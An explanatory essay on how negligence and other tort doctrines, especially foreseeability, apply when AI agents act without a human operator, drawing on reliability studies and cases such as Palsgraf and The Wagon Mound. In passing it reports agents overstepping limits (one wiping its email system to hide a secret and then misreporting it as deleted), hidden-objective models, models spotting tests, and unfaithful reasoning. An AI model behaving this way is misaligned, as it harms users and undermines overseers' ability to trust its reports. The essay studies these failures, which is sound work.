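# Foreseeability, liability and safeguards when AI systems act without a human operator

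## Machines that act without an operator, and how the law assigns the cost of accidents

An AI agent is a computer system that receives a goal from a person and then chooses and carries out the steps towards it. Most agents today consist of a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, connected to tools for searching files, running programs, sending messages or making payments. Some work for hours or days with nobody approving or watching each step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's Claude model worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days on the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem and wrote 13 million lines of proof code.

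When an AI agent books operating theatres or steers a car, its mistakes can kill. Tort law, the law of accidents, then decides whether the injured person bears the loss or someone else has to pay for it. Courts developed that law for harm done by people, and it depends heavily on what a particular person knew and could have prevented. Often that person was the operator, meaning someone who approves, steers or watches a machine closely enough to stop a harmful act in time. This includes a driver but not a manager who reads last week's log, because the acts in the log have already had their effect.

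### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe an operator as in, on or out of the loop, but they use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop when the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop when the system proceeds by default but the person can block, change or override what it does. People are out of the loop when nobody holds either position while the system runs.

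A single car can put its driver in, on and out of the loop. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car asks for confirmation of each one. The driver is on the loop for routing, because the car picks its own route around traffic but the driver can overrule it. In an emergency the driver is out of the loop, because the car brakes faster than anyone could react. Baum and Laux add that someone who adjusted the brake's sensitivity beforehand still has a kind of control, which they call anticipatory and class as a form of being on the loop. That control is real, but nobody can use it at the moment the car brakes.

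A computer with a human in the loop waits for the human's approval before acting, while one with a human on the loop acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time, even if the human is away. Baum and Laux stress that to be a useful check, a person in the right position also needs the information, the ability and the authority to intervene.

People tend to move from approving each of an agent's actions to watching it work and stepping in when needed. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user by default to approve every action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that newer users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners, which suggests that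 many of them were watching the agent instead of approving each action. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving steps one at a time becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

These figures come from one company and rely on Claude's own classifications. They cover late 2025 and early 2026, when only one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The 11-day proof followed within a year.

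Leaving the checking to users is awkward for another reason. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents that ask for approval as they work blur the line between user and overseer. Someone who delegated a task to avoid doing it now also has to check that the agent does it safely.

### How much the machine decides

The loop describes where the person stands. A separate scale describes how much of the work the software controls. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, all of them at the AI platform Hugging Face, set out five levels. In a hospital booking office they might look like this:

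| Level | The model controls | People control | In the booking office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, simple processor | Nothing in the program's course | Everything | Summarises a referral letter for a clerk |
| 1, router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | How each path works | Sends the letter to the urgent or the routine queue |
| 2, tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | The task and the order of its steps | Picks a booking tool and fills in patient, room and time |
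| 3, multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how, and when to stop | Which tools exist | Keeps rearranging the surgery list until no further change seems needed |
| 4, fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | Nothing while it runs | Writes and runs a new program for ranking patients |

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risk to people grows as users give up more control, and that nobody should build level 4 systems. They argue this by reviewing products and earlier research against values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, but do not count accidents at each level.

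The top of the scale is also hard to apply. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, early 2026), an article on American negligence law, said that no level 4 agent was publicly available and put Claude Code's teams of agents at level 3. Yet coding agents do write and run new code, which is how the table defines level 4. Mitchell and colleagues elsewhere narrow the definition to code "beyond predefined constraints", so whether a coding agent reaches level 4 depends on how tightly someone has restricted it.

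A system's autonomy depends on a choice, not just on its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* develops this point into a rival scale, which ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A developer can make a very capable model consult the user before each action, or let the same model run alone. A crude program that can only do arithmetic is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. This matters for liability because somebody decided to let the system run without an operator, and a court can ask whether that decision was careful.

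Even at the highest levels of autonomy, the user normally still sets the goal. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, separate "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. The agent works out the means, revises them as new information comes in, and may recruit other agents to help. If a traveller tells an agent to cut the cost of a trip, it might cancel her insurance, which does cut the cost but is not something she told it to do. She knows what she asked for but cannot say which acts will follow. Often the system's makers cannot either, because such systems are complex, with too many interacting parts and situations for anyone to list the outcomes, and opaque, in that nobody can read the reasons for an act from their inner workings.

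### The chain from developer to victim

Several firms usually stand behind one agent. In the account that Reed and colleagues give, the developer builds and trains the model. A deployer adapts it for a particular use and puts it to work, and there may be several deployers in one chain. The user sets the task. At the far end is the person who experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. (The EU's AI Act, the Union's main statute on AI, uses the words differently: its "provider" is the developer, and its "deployer" is whoever uses the system under their own authority.)

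The developer, the deployer and the user each know something the others don't. The developer knows the model's limits and how it has failed before, but not what people will use it for. The deployer adapts the agent to the setting where harm can happen, but is often a smaller firm with less technical skill than the developer. The user understands that setting best but may never have heard of the failures the developer found. Firms withhold some of this knowledge from those further down the chain to protect commercial secrets. Other risks arise only when one firm's component interacts with another's. The victim typically knows the least about the risks and has no control over the system.

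Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, would generally place the cost of accidents on the developer, as the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread their cost through the price. He would hold users responsible when they understand the danger, as when a doctor relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, object to placing the whole burden on any single party, since that party would then be responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. Herbosch partly agrees, because he would have a user's responsibility grow with the user's ability to make an informed choice. But sharing the burden among several firms makes it harder for an injured person to hold any of them liable.

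### The basic forms of liability

Negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, is the default route to compensation in American and English law. For example, a driver who knocks a cyclist down while looking at her phone could be liable in negligence. American lawyers commonly divide negligence into five elements, and the claimant has to prove all of them.

First, the defendant must have a legal duty to take care towards people like the claimant, as drivers do towards other road users. The defendant breaches that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, for example by not watching the road while driving. The breach is a factual cause of the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If the cyclist swerved in front of the car too late for any driver to stop, the phone made no difference and the claim fails.

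Proximate cause, which English lawyers call remoteness, excludes liability for harms too loosely connected to the danger that made the conduct careless. Suppose the cyclist gets up unhurt, waits at the roadside for the police, and is struck by lightning. He would have been elsewhere without the collision, but the risk of lightning is not what makes it careless to use a phone while driving. The last element is injury, since a near miss, however reckless, supports no claim for compensation. English lawyers often count fewer elements. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) lists a duty of care, a breach, and loss that the breach caused. Foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person would have anticipated, enters at several of these stages, and Abungu finds that American courts use it for duty, breach and proximate cause.

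Product liability applies to the makers of defective products. In the United States, a product has a design defect if the maker could reasonably have made it safer, and a manufacturing defect if something went wrong in production. Makers must also warn of dangers. Under EU and English law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect. Herbosch observes that most harmful AI outputs stem from training and not from a faulty sensor or component, so American lawyers usually treat them as matters of design. The parties must then argue again about what the maker could reasonably have done.

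Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if the claimant does not prove carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a person, however good the cage was, though the claimant must still prove that the tiger caused the injury. American law applies the same principle to manufacturing defects, so it matters a great deal whether a bad AI output counts as a manufacturing defect or another kind.

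Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another person's wrong, most often an employer for an employee who was careless at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which prepares statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on who is liable when AI causes harm. The statement is not binding, but senior lawyers drafted it. On its analysis, which Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises, an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses the system. Hospitals may face a stricter rule because they owe patients a non-delegable duty. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that hospitals cannot shed this responsibility for safe treatment by giving the task to someone else.

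### What goes when the operator goes

For most of the history of machinery, a person was at the controls, which made it easier for courts to assign liability for accidents. A train driver or crane operator could see the situation and control the machine, so a court could compare what she did with what a careful person would have done. Her act was usually the last human act before the injury, which kept the chain of causes short. She also usually had an employer who was vicariously liable for her carelessness and had the money or insurance to pay.

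The same facts made the operator the last safeguard. She could see the danger and stop the machine, even in situations its designers had never thought of. She was an imperfect safeguard because people at controls get tired, and Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may eventually rubber-stamp them. But without her, the victim loses both the most obvious defendant and the one person who might have prevented the accident.

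When an AI system causes an accident without an operator, the people who trained the model, adapted it or chose to leave it running unwatched all acted earlier. They knew in general terms that it might fail, and they controlled its settings and permissions but not the particular act. A lawyer might try to assign responsibility by comparing the system to a human representative the user had appointed, or to a machine she had chosen for the job. Reed and colleagues reply that legal responsibility for a representative's acts or a machine's failure is not absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. They suspect that rules built on human foresight will become "increasingly unworkable" for such systems. Herbosch expects existing law to cope with targeted adjustments. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address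 AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce sees no need for a special regime in England.

Abungu offers a case to test these views. A hospital relies on an AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Suppose the agent does this overnight, when no staff are approving or watching its changes, and nobody sees the new list until morning. Suppose also that one company developed the underlying model, a second adapted it for hospitals, and the hospital set the goal and switched the agent on. Nobody at any of the three organizations decided to move that patient.

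## Why complexity and opacity together make harm hard to predict

To foresee the death in the hospital example, someone would have needed either a list of everything the scheduling agent might do, including this reordering, or enough understanding of the agent to work out how it would treat that patient's records. Nobody could have compiled the list because the agent was too complex, and its opacity prevented anyone from understanding it that well.

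### Three properties that can occur apart

A complex system has more possible outcomes than anyone can list, and an opaque one has inner workings that even its makers cannot read. A system is unpredictable when nobody can say which particular act it will take, even if they know how often it fails overall. A system can be unpredictable without being complex or opaque. For example, nobody can predict the next number on a roulette wheel, even though its possible outcomes are easy to list and everyone can see how it works.

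A system can be complex but readable. Suppose the hospital once scheduled surgery with a program of several hundred rules written by hand. Twenty patients can be put in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, so nobody could check every list the program might produce. But if one rule forbids placing a routine case above an emergency, an engineer can read that rule, confirm that no other rule overrides it, and know that every list will follow it. If the program does something odd, she can trace the rule responsible.

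A system can also be simple but opaque. For example, a small neural network might take ten yes-or-no answers about a patient and return "urgent" or "routine". Nobody can explain its results, because they come from numbers adjusted during training, not from written rules, and the numbers mean nothing to a reader. But there are only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so staff could test them all and record the results. Until someone retrained the network, they could then predict its output for any patient, even though they could not explain it.

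An agent built on a large language model is both complex and opaque. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters, and it reads letters, emails and other free text too varied to list in full. Its own earlier steps also change the situation it faces next. Staff cannot test every case, and engineers cannot find a readable rule that covers the rest. They can predict the agent's behaviour only by running it many times and generalising from the results. Abungu blames the opacity on developers who put performance ahead of readability, but a hospital that agrees with him still has to rely on such tests.

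People can predict what a human booking clerk will do, even though she is also complex and opaque, largely by imagining themselves in her place. This works because she thinks much as they do. Reed and colleagues argue that agents are harder to predict than employees because their decisions do not follow the same mental processes. An agent may confuse correlation with causation, or tolerate a risk that its user would refuse. If old records show that patients with postponed operations usually did well, for example, an agent might treat postponement as safe, when doctors had postponed operations only for stable patients. Agents trained on human writing do often act as a sensible person would, which makes the exceptions harder to foresee.

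According to SCL, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and gives three marks of such a technology: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the outputs. The definition names no technique, so it would still apply if AI moved away from language models. It is also narrower than engineers' idea of autonomy, which would cover an arithmetic program left running all day. Such a program lacks the Taskforce's marks because anyone can predict its output. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce concentrates on autonomy because English private law has never before had to deal with it in anything except humans. Complexity is not one of the three marks, though A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the statement lists complex supply chains as a separate, practical source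 of uncertainty.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for or can understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly and automatically for people to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are common.

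His leading case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument made it look as if the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted, though each of these faults was minor on its own.

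Removing the operator usually tightens the coupling. Suppose that within seconds of the scheduling agent's change, other software gives away the heart patient's intensive-care bed and reassigns the surgeon. By morning the patient's slot is gone. If a nurse had to read the list before anything else happened, staff would have hours to correct the same mistake. Opacity adds a difficulty mostly absent from the plants Perrow studied, because the reason for an agent's choice may stay hidden even after an accident. Investigators at Three Mile Island could later work out what each valve had done and why.

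Perrow's critics studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. They gave much of the credit to trained people who watch for small signs of trouble and have the authority to stop everything. These findings are reassuring for a hospital that keeps such people on duty, but less so for one that leaves the agent alone overnight, because it has removed part of what made those organisations safe.

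### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks make rare errors likely. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a task takes 1,000 steps. If an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at another, the chance of finishing with no errors is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The agent finishes without error only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks without error, it would have to average no more than about one error per 100,000 steps.

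Real steps are not independent, since an agent that misreads a date early may get everything that depends on it wrong. If errors cluster like this while the average error rate stays the same, more runs have no errors, but the runs that do have errors have more of them. Agents can also catch their own mistakes, especially with help. Claude had a proof checker that rejected invalid steps during its 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but no such checker exists for surgery lists. Many errors are also harmless. The 37% is therefore not a forecast for any real agent, but it shows why a good record on short tasks is weak evidence about long ones.

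### How consistent agents are

If an agent always failed at the same tasks, its users could learn not to give it those tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents are this consistent. They gave 165 general office-type tasks and 26 customer-service tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted each task five times.

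They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores 0.36. Averaged over the tasks, the agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the detailed results. The least accurate agent, which completed only 17% of its tasks, still scored 0.80 because it failed so dependably. (Older copies of the paper give lower scores, because a mistake in the formula counted any task with mixed results as a zero.)

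Language models normally choose each word partly at random. The researchers switched this randomness off in the models that allowed it, but results can still vary with tiny rounding differences or server load. Many agents also coped well when a tool broke down but did worse when the researchers rephrased the same request, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they succeeded about 80% of the time. But calibration only measures averages. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't be used to identify the tasks it failed. To test whether confidence distinguished successes from failures, the researchers compared successful tasks with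 failed ones and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%. The agents scored between 54% and 75%, and the most accurate of the 15 scored 54%.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability, though the newest models broke rules less often. The study covers just two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, it gives reason to doubt that reliability improves automatically with ability. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that firms should test agents repeatedly on the same task, and more often where mistakes would do more harm.

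Working longer seems to make an AI model's errors more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. A scheduling agent that always ranks elderly patients too low is biased, and a tester could find and correct this. An agent that occasionally ranks a patient wrongly for no repeatable reason has high variance.

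Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Chinese Qwen3 models, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain it. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers expect some future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they tested models from 2025, and the random share of error can rise while total error falls. Combining several answers reduced the randomness, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken,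 such as giving away a hospital bed.

Laboratory tasks leave out much of what agents meet in use, such as requests from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the power to run commands, then invited 20 AI researchers to interact with them over two weeks and try to break them. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after asking for confirmation, it wiped its whole email set-up. The owner had to rebuild the set-up, and the email was still in the online mailbox. Another agent refused to hand over a social security number but then forwarded the full email that contained it.

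Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on the same Claude model. When a researcher separately asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Each agent had its own memory and its own history with the researcher, which may explain the difference better than chance does. Even a developer who knew everything about the model would not have known those histories, so could not have predicted which agent would comply. Shapira and colleagues describe 11 such cases but do not estimate how often they happen. The agents were early prototypes with buggy software, and people prompted most of what they did. The study can still show which kinds of failure are possible, because that takes only one example of each.

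### What a clean test record proves

An agent that passes 3,000 tests without a failure may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. A worse agent would probably have failed at least once, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but cannot claim more than that. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at about 3 divided by n after n tests without a failure.

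An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs will fail about 1,000 times in a million. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million runs, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. OpenAI uses the same arithmetic for its sampling. In 100,000 conversations, it has a 95% chance of seeing a type of failure at least once if the true rate is about 3 in 100,000.

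The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Results on three thousand neatly typed referral letters prove little about how a system will handle a scanned letter with a stain over the diagnosis. Models can also often recognise a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell real conversations from tests, labelled conventional tests as tests almost every time and real conversations as tests only 5.4% of the time. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results overstate its safety.

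OpenAI tests new models on real conversations. It takes recent chats, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the replacements contain misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and later compared them with the actual rates. Across this release and several earlier ones, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate is 10. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. OpenAI has also replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents, with another model simulating the tools so that the untested agent could not damage live systems.

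These are good forecasts of rates, but OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also mostly replays single replies, while an agent working overnight takes many steps that build on each other. And past conversations may differ from what people ask of a new and more capable model.

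*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing. The paper reports that the risk from the most dangerous queries grows in a regular pattern as the number of queries rises. Extending that pattern made it possible to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the query volume tested. The forecast depends on the pattern continuing, and it estimates how often a failure will happen, not when.

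### Whether a model's explanation can be trusted

If testing cannot show what an agent will do next, its written reasoning might. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. If this text reflected what actually drove the model, a monitor could use it to spot a dangerous act in advance, and an investigator could read it afterwards.

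In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. The researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same problem, reports that in Anthropic's test Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that swayed it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that admitted it, so the detail in an explanation is not a sign that it is honest. Reed and colleagues go further and say that a model's explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth".

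That is probably too strong, because a multiple-choice hint is easy to use without writing anything down. The evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps. Planning a complicated attack on a computer network might therefore show up in the written reasoning, while a slight tendency to rank one kind of patient too low might not. The 25% and 39% also describe models that are now well over a year old. Even so, a hospital that reads a sensible reason in its agent's notes knows only that the agent wrote it, not whether the agent acted on it. An agent's account of what it did can also be wrong, as when Ash reported that the secret had been deleted while the email was still in the mailbox.

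### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to reduce opacity by studying a model's internal calculations directly. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then trace how one pattern sets off another. They can test their findings by suppressing a pattern and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, an explanation it had presumably picked up from human writing. The researchers could tell that this account was false because they could see the method the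 model had actually used.

Anthropic said that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that it captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short ones. A researcher needed several hours to understand the computation on a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent that reorganises surgery overnight may read and write thousands of times as much. Researchers have since worked on more systematic ways to compare a model's stated reasoning with its underlying computation, as in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026).

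Interpretability has also helped to reveal general tendencies. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. A developer who knows that a model has such a tendency can warn customers or retrain it. Unlike the old program's rule against ranking routine cases above emergencies, however, this knowledge does not let anyone predict what the model will do with a particular patient's records.

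### Predicting an act and knowing a rate or kind

People can therefore know a good deal about an agent's failures without being able to predict any particular one. They may know roughly how often a kind of failure happens, as OpenAI does when it forecasts misbehaviour per 100,000 messages. Or they may know that a kind of failure can happen but not how often. *Agents of Chaos*, for example, reports that an agent may destroy an email system to protect a secret. Testers can count only the failures they recognise, so they need to know about a kind of failure before they can measure its rate.

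The more runs a party is responsible for, the more it can predict from an error rate. Suppose the scheduling agent places a critically ill patient dangerously low on 1 list in 1,000, and 500 hospitals each use it for one list a night. The chance of such a mistake on tonight's list at one hospital is 0.1%. Over a year, that hospital has about a 31% chance of at least one. The developer, whose agent produces 3,500 lists a week, has a 97% chance of at least one in any given week. The developer can be almost certain that its agent will soon endanger a patient, but have no way of knowing which patient, at which hospital, or why.

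## What the law requires someone to foresee

Negligence law makes people pay only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. A developer who is sure that its agent will endanger some patient, but cannot say which one, therefore has the beginnings of a legal defence. It can argue that nobody can foresee what a complex and opaque agent will do, so nobody is liable when such an agent hurts someone.

The defence uses "foresee" in two senses. Courts that require foreseeable harm usually mean harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have anticipated. When engineers admit that they cannot foresee what an agent will do, they mean its particular acts. The scheduling agent's developer could not have known that the agent would move this heart patient on this night, but anyone who sells software for ranking patients knows that it may rank one of them wrongly. The harm can therefore be foreseeable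 in the legal sense even though the developer could not predict the act that caused it.

But a "kind" of harm can be defined broadly or narrowly. The family's lawyer will describe the death as an injury caused by a scheduling error, which sounds foreseeable. The developer's lawyer will describe it as the result of an obscure interaction between the agent's planning and one hospital's records, which doesn't. Both descriptions are accurate, and courts have struggled for a century over how much detail such a description should include. The answer depends on which element of negligence they are considering.

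### Duty and the woman on the platform

The best-known American case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man board a moving train and dislodged his package. It contained fireworks, which exploded on the rails and toppled some scales onto Helen Palsgraf, a passenger many feet away (Owen, 2009). She sued the railway and lost in New York's highest court.

Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards may have been careless towards the man with the package, but nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing where Palsgraf was, so the railway owed her no duty. He called negligence "a term of relation", a phrase Kaye quotes from his opinion. Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that courts should deal with far-fetched injuries under proximate cause.

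The disagreement affects who decides the case. In the United States a judge rules on duty, while a jury normally decides breach and proximate cause. A judge who finds at the duty stage that the harm was unforeseeable can end the claim before any jury hears it.

*The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) reviewed the case law of every American jurisdiction. Abungu builds on that survey, finds that little has changed since, and reports that nearly all courts still treat foreseeability as relevant to duty. They split almost evenly over whether what must be foreseeable is the harm, the harm to the particular plaintiff, the risk, or something unspecified. Most look closely at the facts of each injury. Others ask whether the defendant created a class of risk that includes the injury, which tends to bring the detailed facts back in. Only a handful consistently ask the general question of whether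 conduct like the defendant's creates a risk of harm.

A few states, including Arizona, Wisconsin and, more recently, New Mexico and Kentucky, have taken foreseeability out of the duty stage altogether. They follow the *Third Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023) describes other variations. Oregon's supreme court leaves foreseeability to the jury except in extreme cases, because it sees negligence as a judgment about community values that judges are no better placed to make than jurors. Minnesota requires the specific facts to be foreseeable but sends close cases to the jury. A judge in one state could therefore reject a claim over an AI agent's error that would reach a jury in another.

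### Breach and the range of possible harm

At the breach stage, courts describe the harm broadly. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. The two drivers were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Jurors are supposed to consider how likely and how serious those dangers looked beforehand, and what precautions the driver could have taken.

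A developer cannot narrow what counts as foreseeable by pointing to gaps in its own testing. In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) imagine a driverless car on a residential street. A ball rolls into the road, and the car hits a child who runs after it. Some manufacturers treat an event as foreseeable only if it falls within limits derived from their simulations, so they would class this accident as unforeseeable if no simulation included a child chasing a ball. But any driver who sees a ball should expect a child, and a court would judge the manufacturer by what a reasonable person would anticipate.

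### Proximate cause and the kind of harm

English law took its modern test of remoteness from an Australian case, *The Wagon Mound* (1961), named after a ship that leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Welders on a nearby wharf dropped molten metal, which set light to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's crew could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. On final appeal, the Privy Council in London held that the company that had chartered the ship did not have to pay for the fire. The company could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage.

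Two years later, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) showed how broadly a court could define a "kind" of harm. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps, while they took a break. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded. The boy fell in and was badly burned. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because the workmen should have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and they did not need to foresee exactly how it would happen.

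In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), by contrast, the Court of Appeal rejected an injured man's claim. A factory worker had knocked an asbestos-cement lid into a vat of molten chemicals at about 800°C. There was no harmful splash, but a minute or two later the heat caused a reaction in the lid that nobody then knew was possible, and the liquid erupted over the claimant, who was standing nearby. The employer could have foreseen burns from a splash, but the judges treated an eruption as a separate danger.

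Both victims were burned by something plainly hot, so a court could have called the harm "burns" in both cases or in neither. The best way to reconcile the decisions is to ask which danger made the conduct careless. The workmen were careless because a lamp might burn a child, and one did, though in a surprising way. If dropping a lid into the vat was careless, it was because the liquid might splash someone, but the splash hurt nobody.

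The heart patient's death looks more like *Hughes*. Letting software rank patients is dangerous because it may put an urgent case too low, and that is what happened, even if nobody can reconstruct why. The developer would have a better argument under *Doughty* if the agent had switched off an operating theatre's ventilation to stop anyone booking it, and patients had caught infections.

Courts sometimes disagree about what was foreseeable, even in the same case. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotten boat on its land, and a boy who was trying to repair it was crushed when it fell on him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that a child might fall through the planks. The House of Lords described the danger more generally, as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and ruled for the boy.

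American courts similarly ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature" as the foreseeable risk. According to Abungu, a claim can fail on foreseeability if the injury was of an unforeseeable type, came about through an unexpected chain of events, or happened to someone outside the area of foreseeable danger. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court considered the death foreseeable.

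The unexpected chain of events is the most promising of these defences for an AI developer, because the developer often cannot explain the chain. Some writers have suggested that a learning system's own behaviour could be a superseding cause, meaning a later event so unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, doubts that this would protect developers completely. He quotes Judge Richard Posner's observation that a zoo cannot avoid liability for an escaped tiger by blaming the tiger. The zoo needed a cage because tigers maul people. Similarly, an erratic ranking is a weak defence for a developer whose job included guarding against erratic rankings. Kowert expects courts to reduce a developer's share of the damages when someone else also contributed to the accident.

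### Whose foresight counts, and when

A court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so the answer can change with the defendant and the evidence. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney Harbour fire brought a second case, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966). This time the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small chance of the oil igniting. The Privy Council held the defendants liable because they had no good reason to run even a small risk of so serious a fire. The wharf owner in the earlier case had little reason to prove that the fire was foreseeable, since its own welders had started it.

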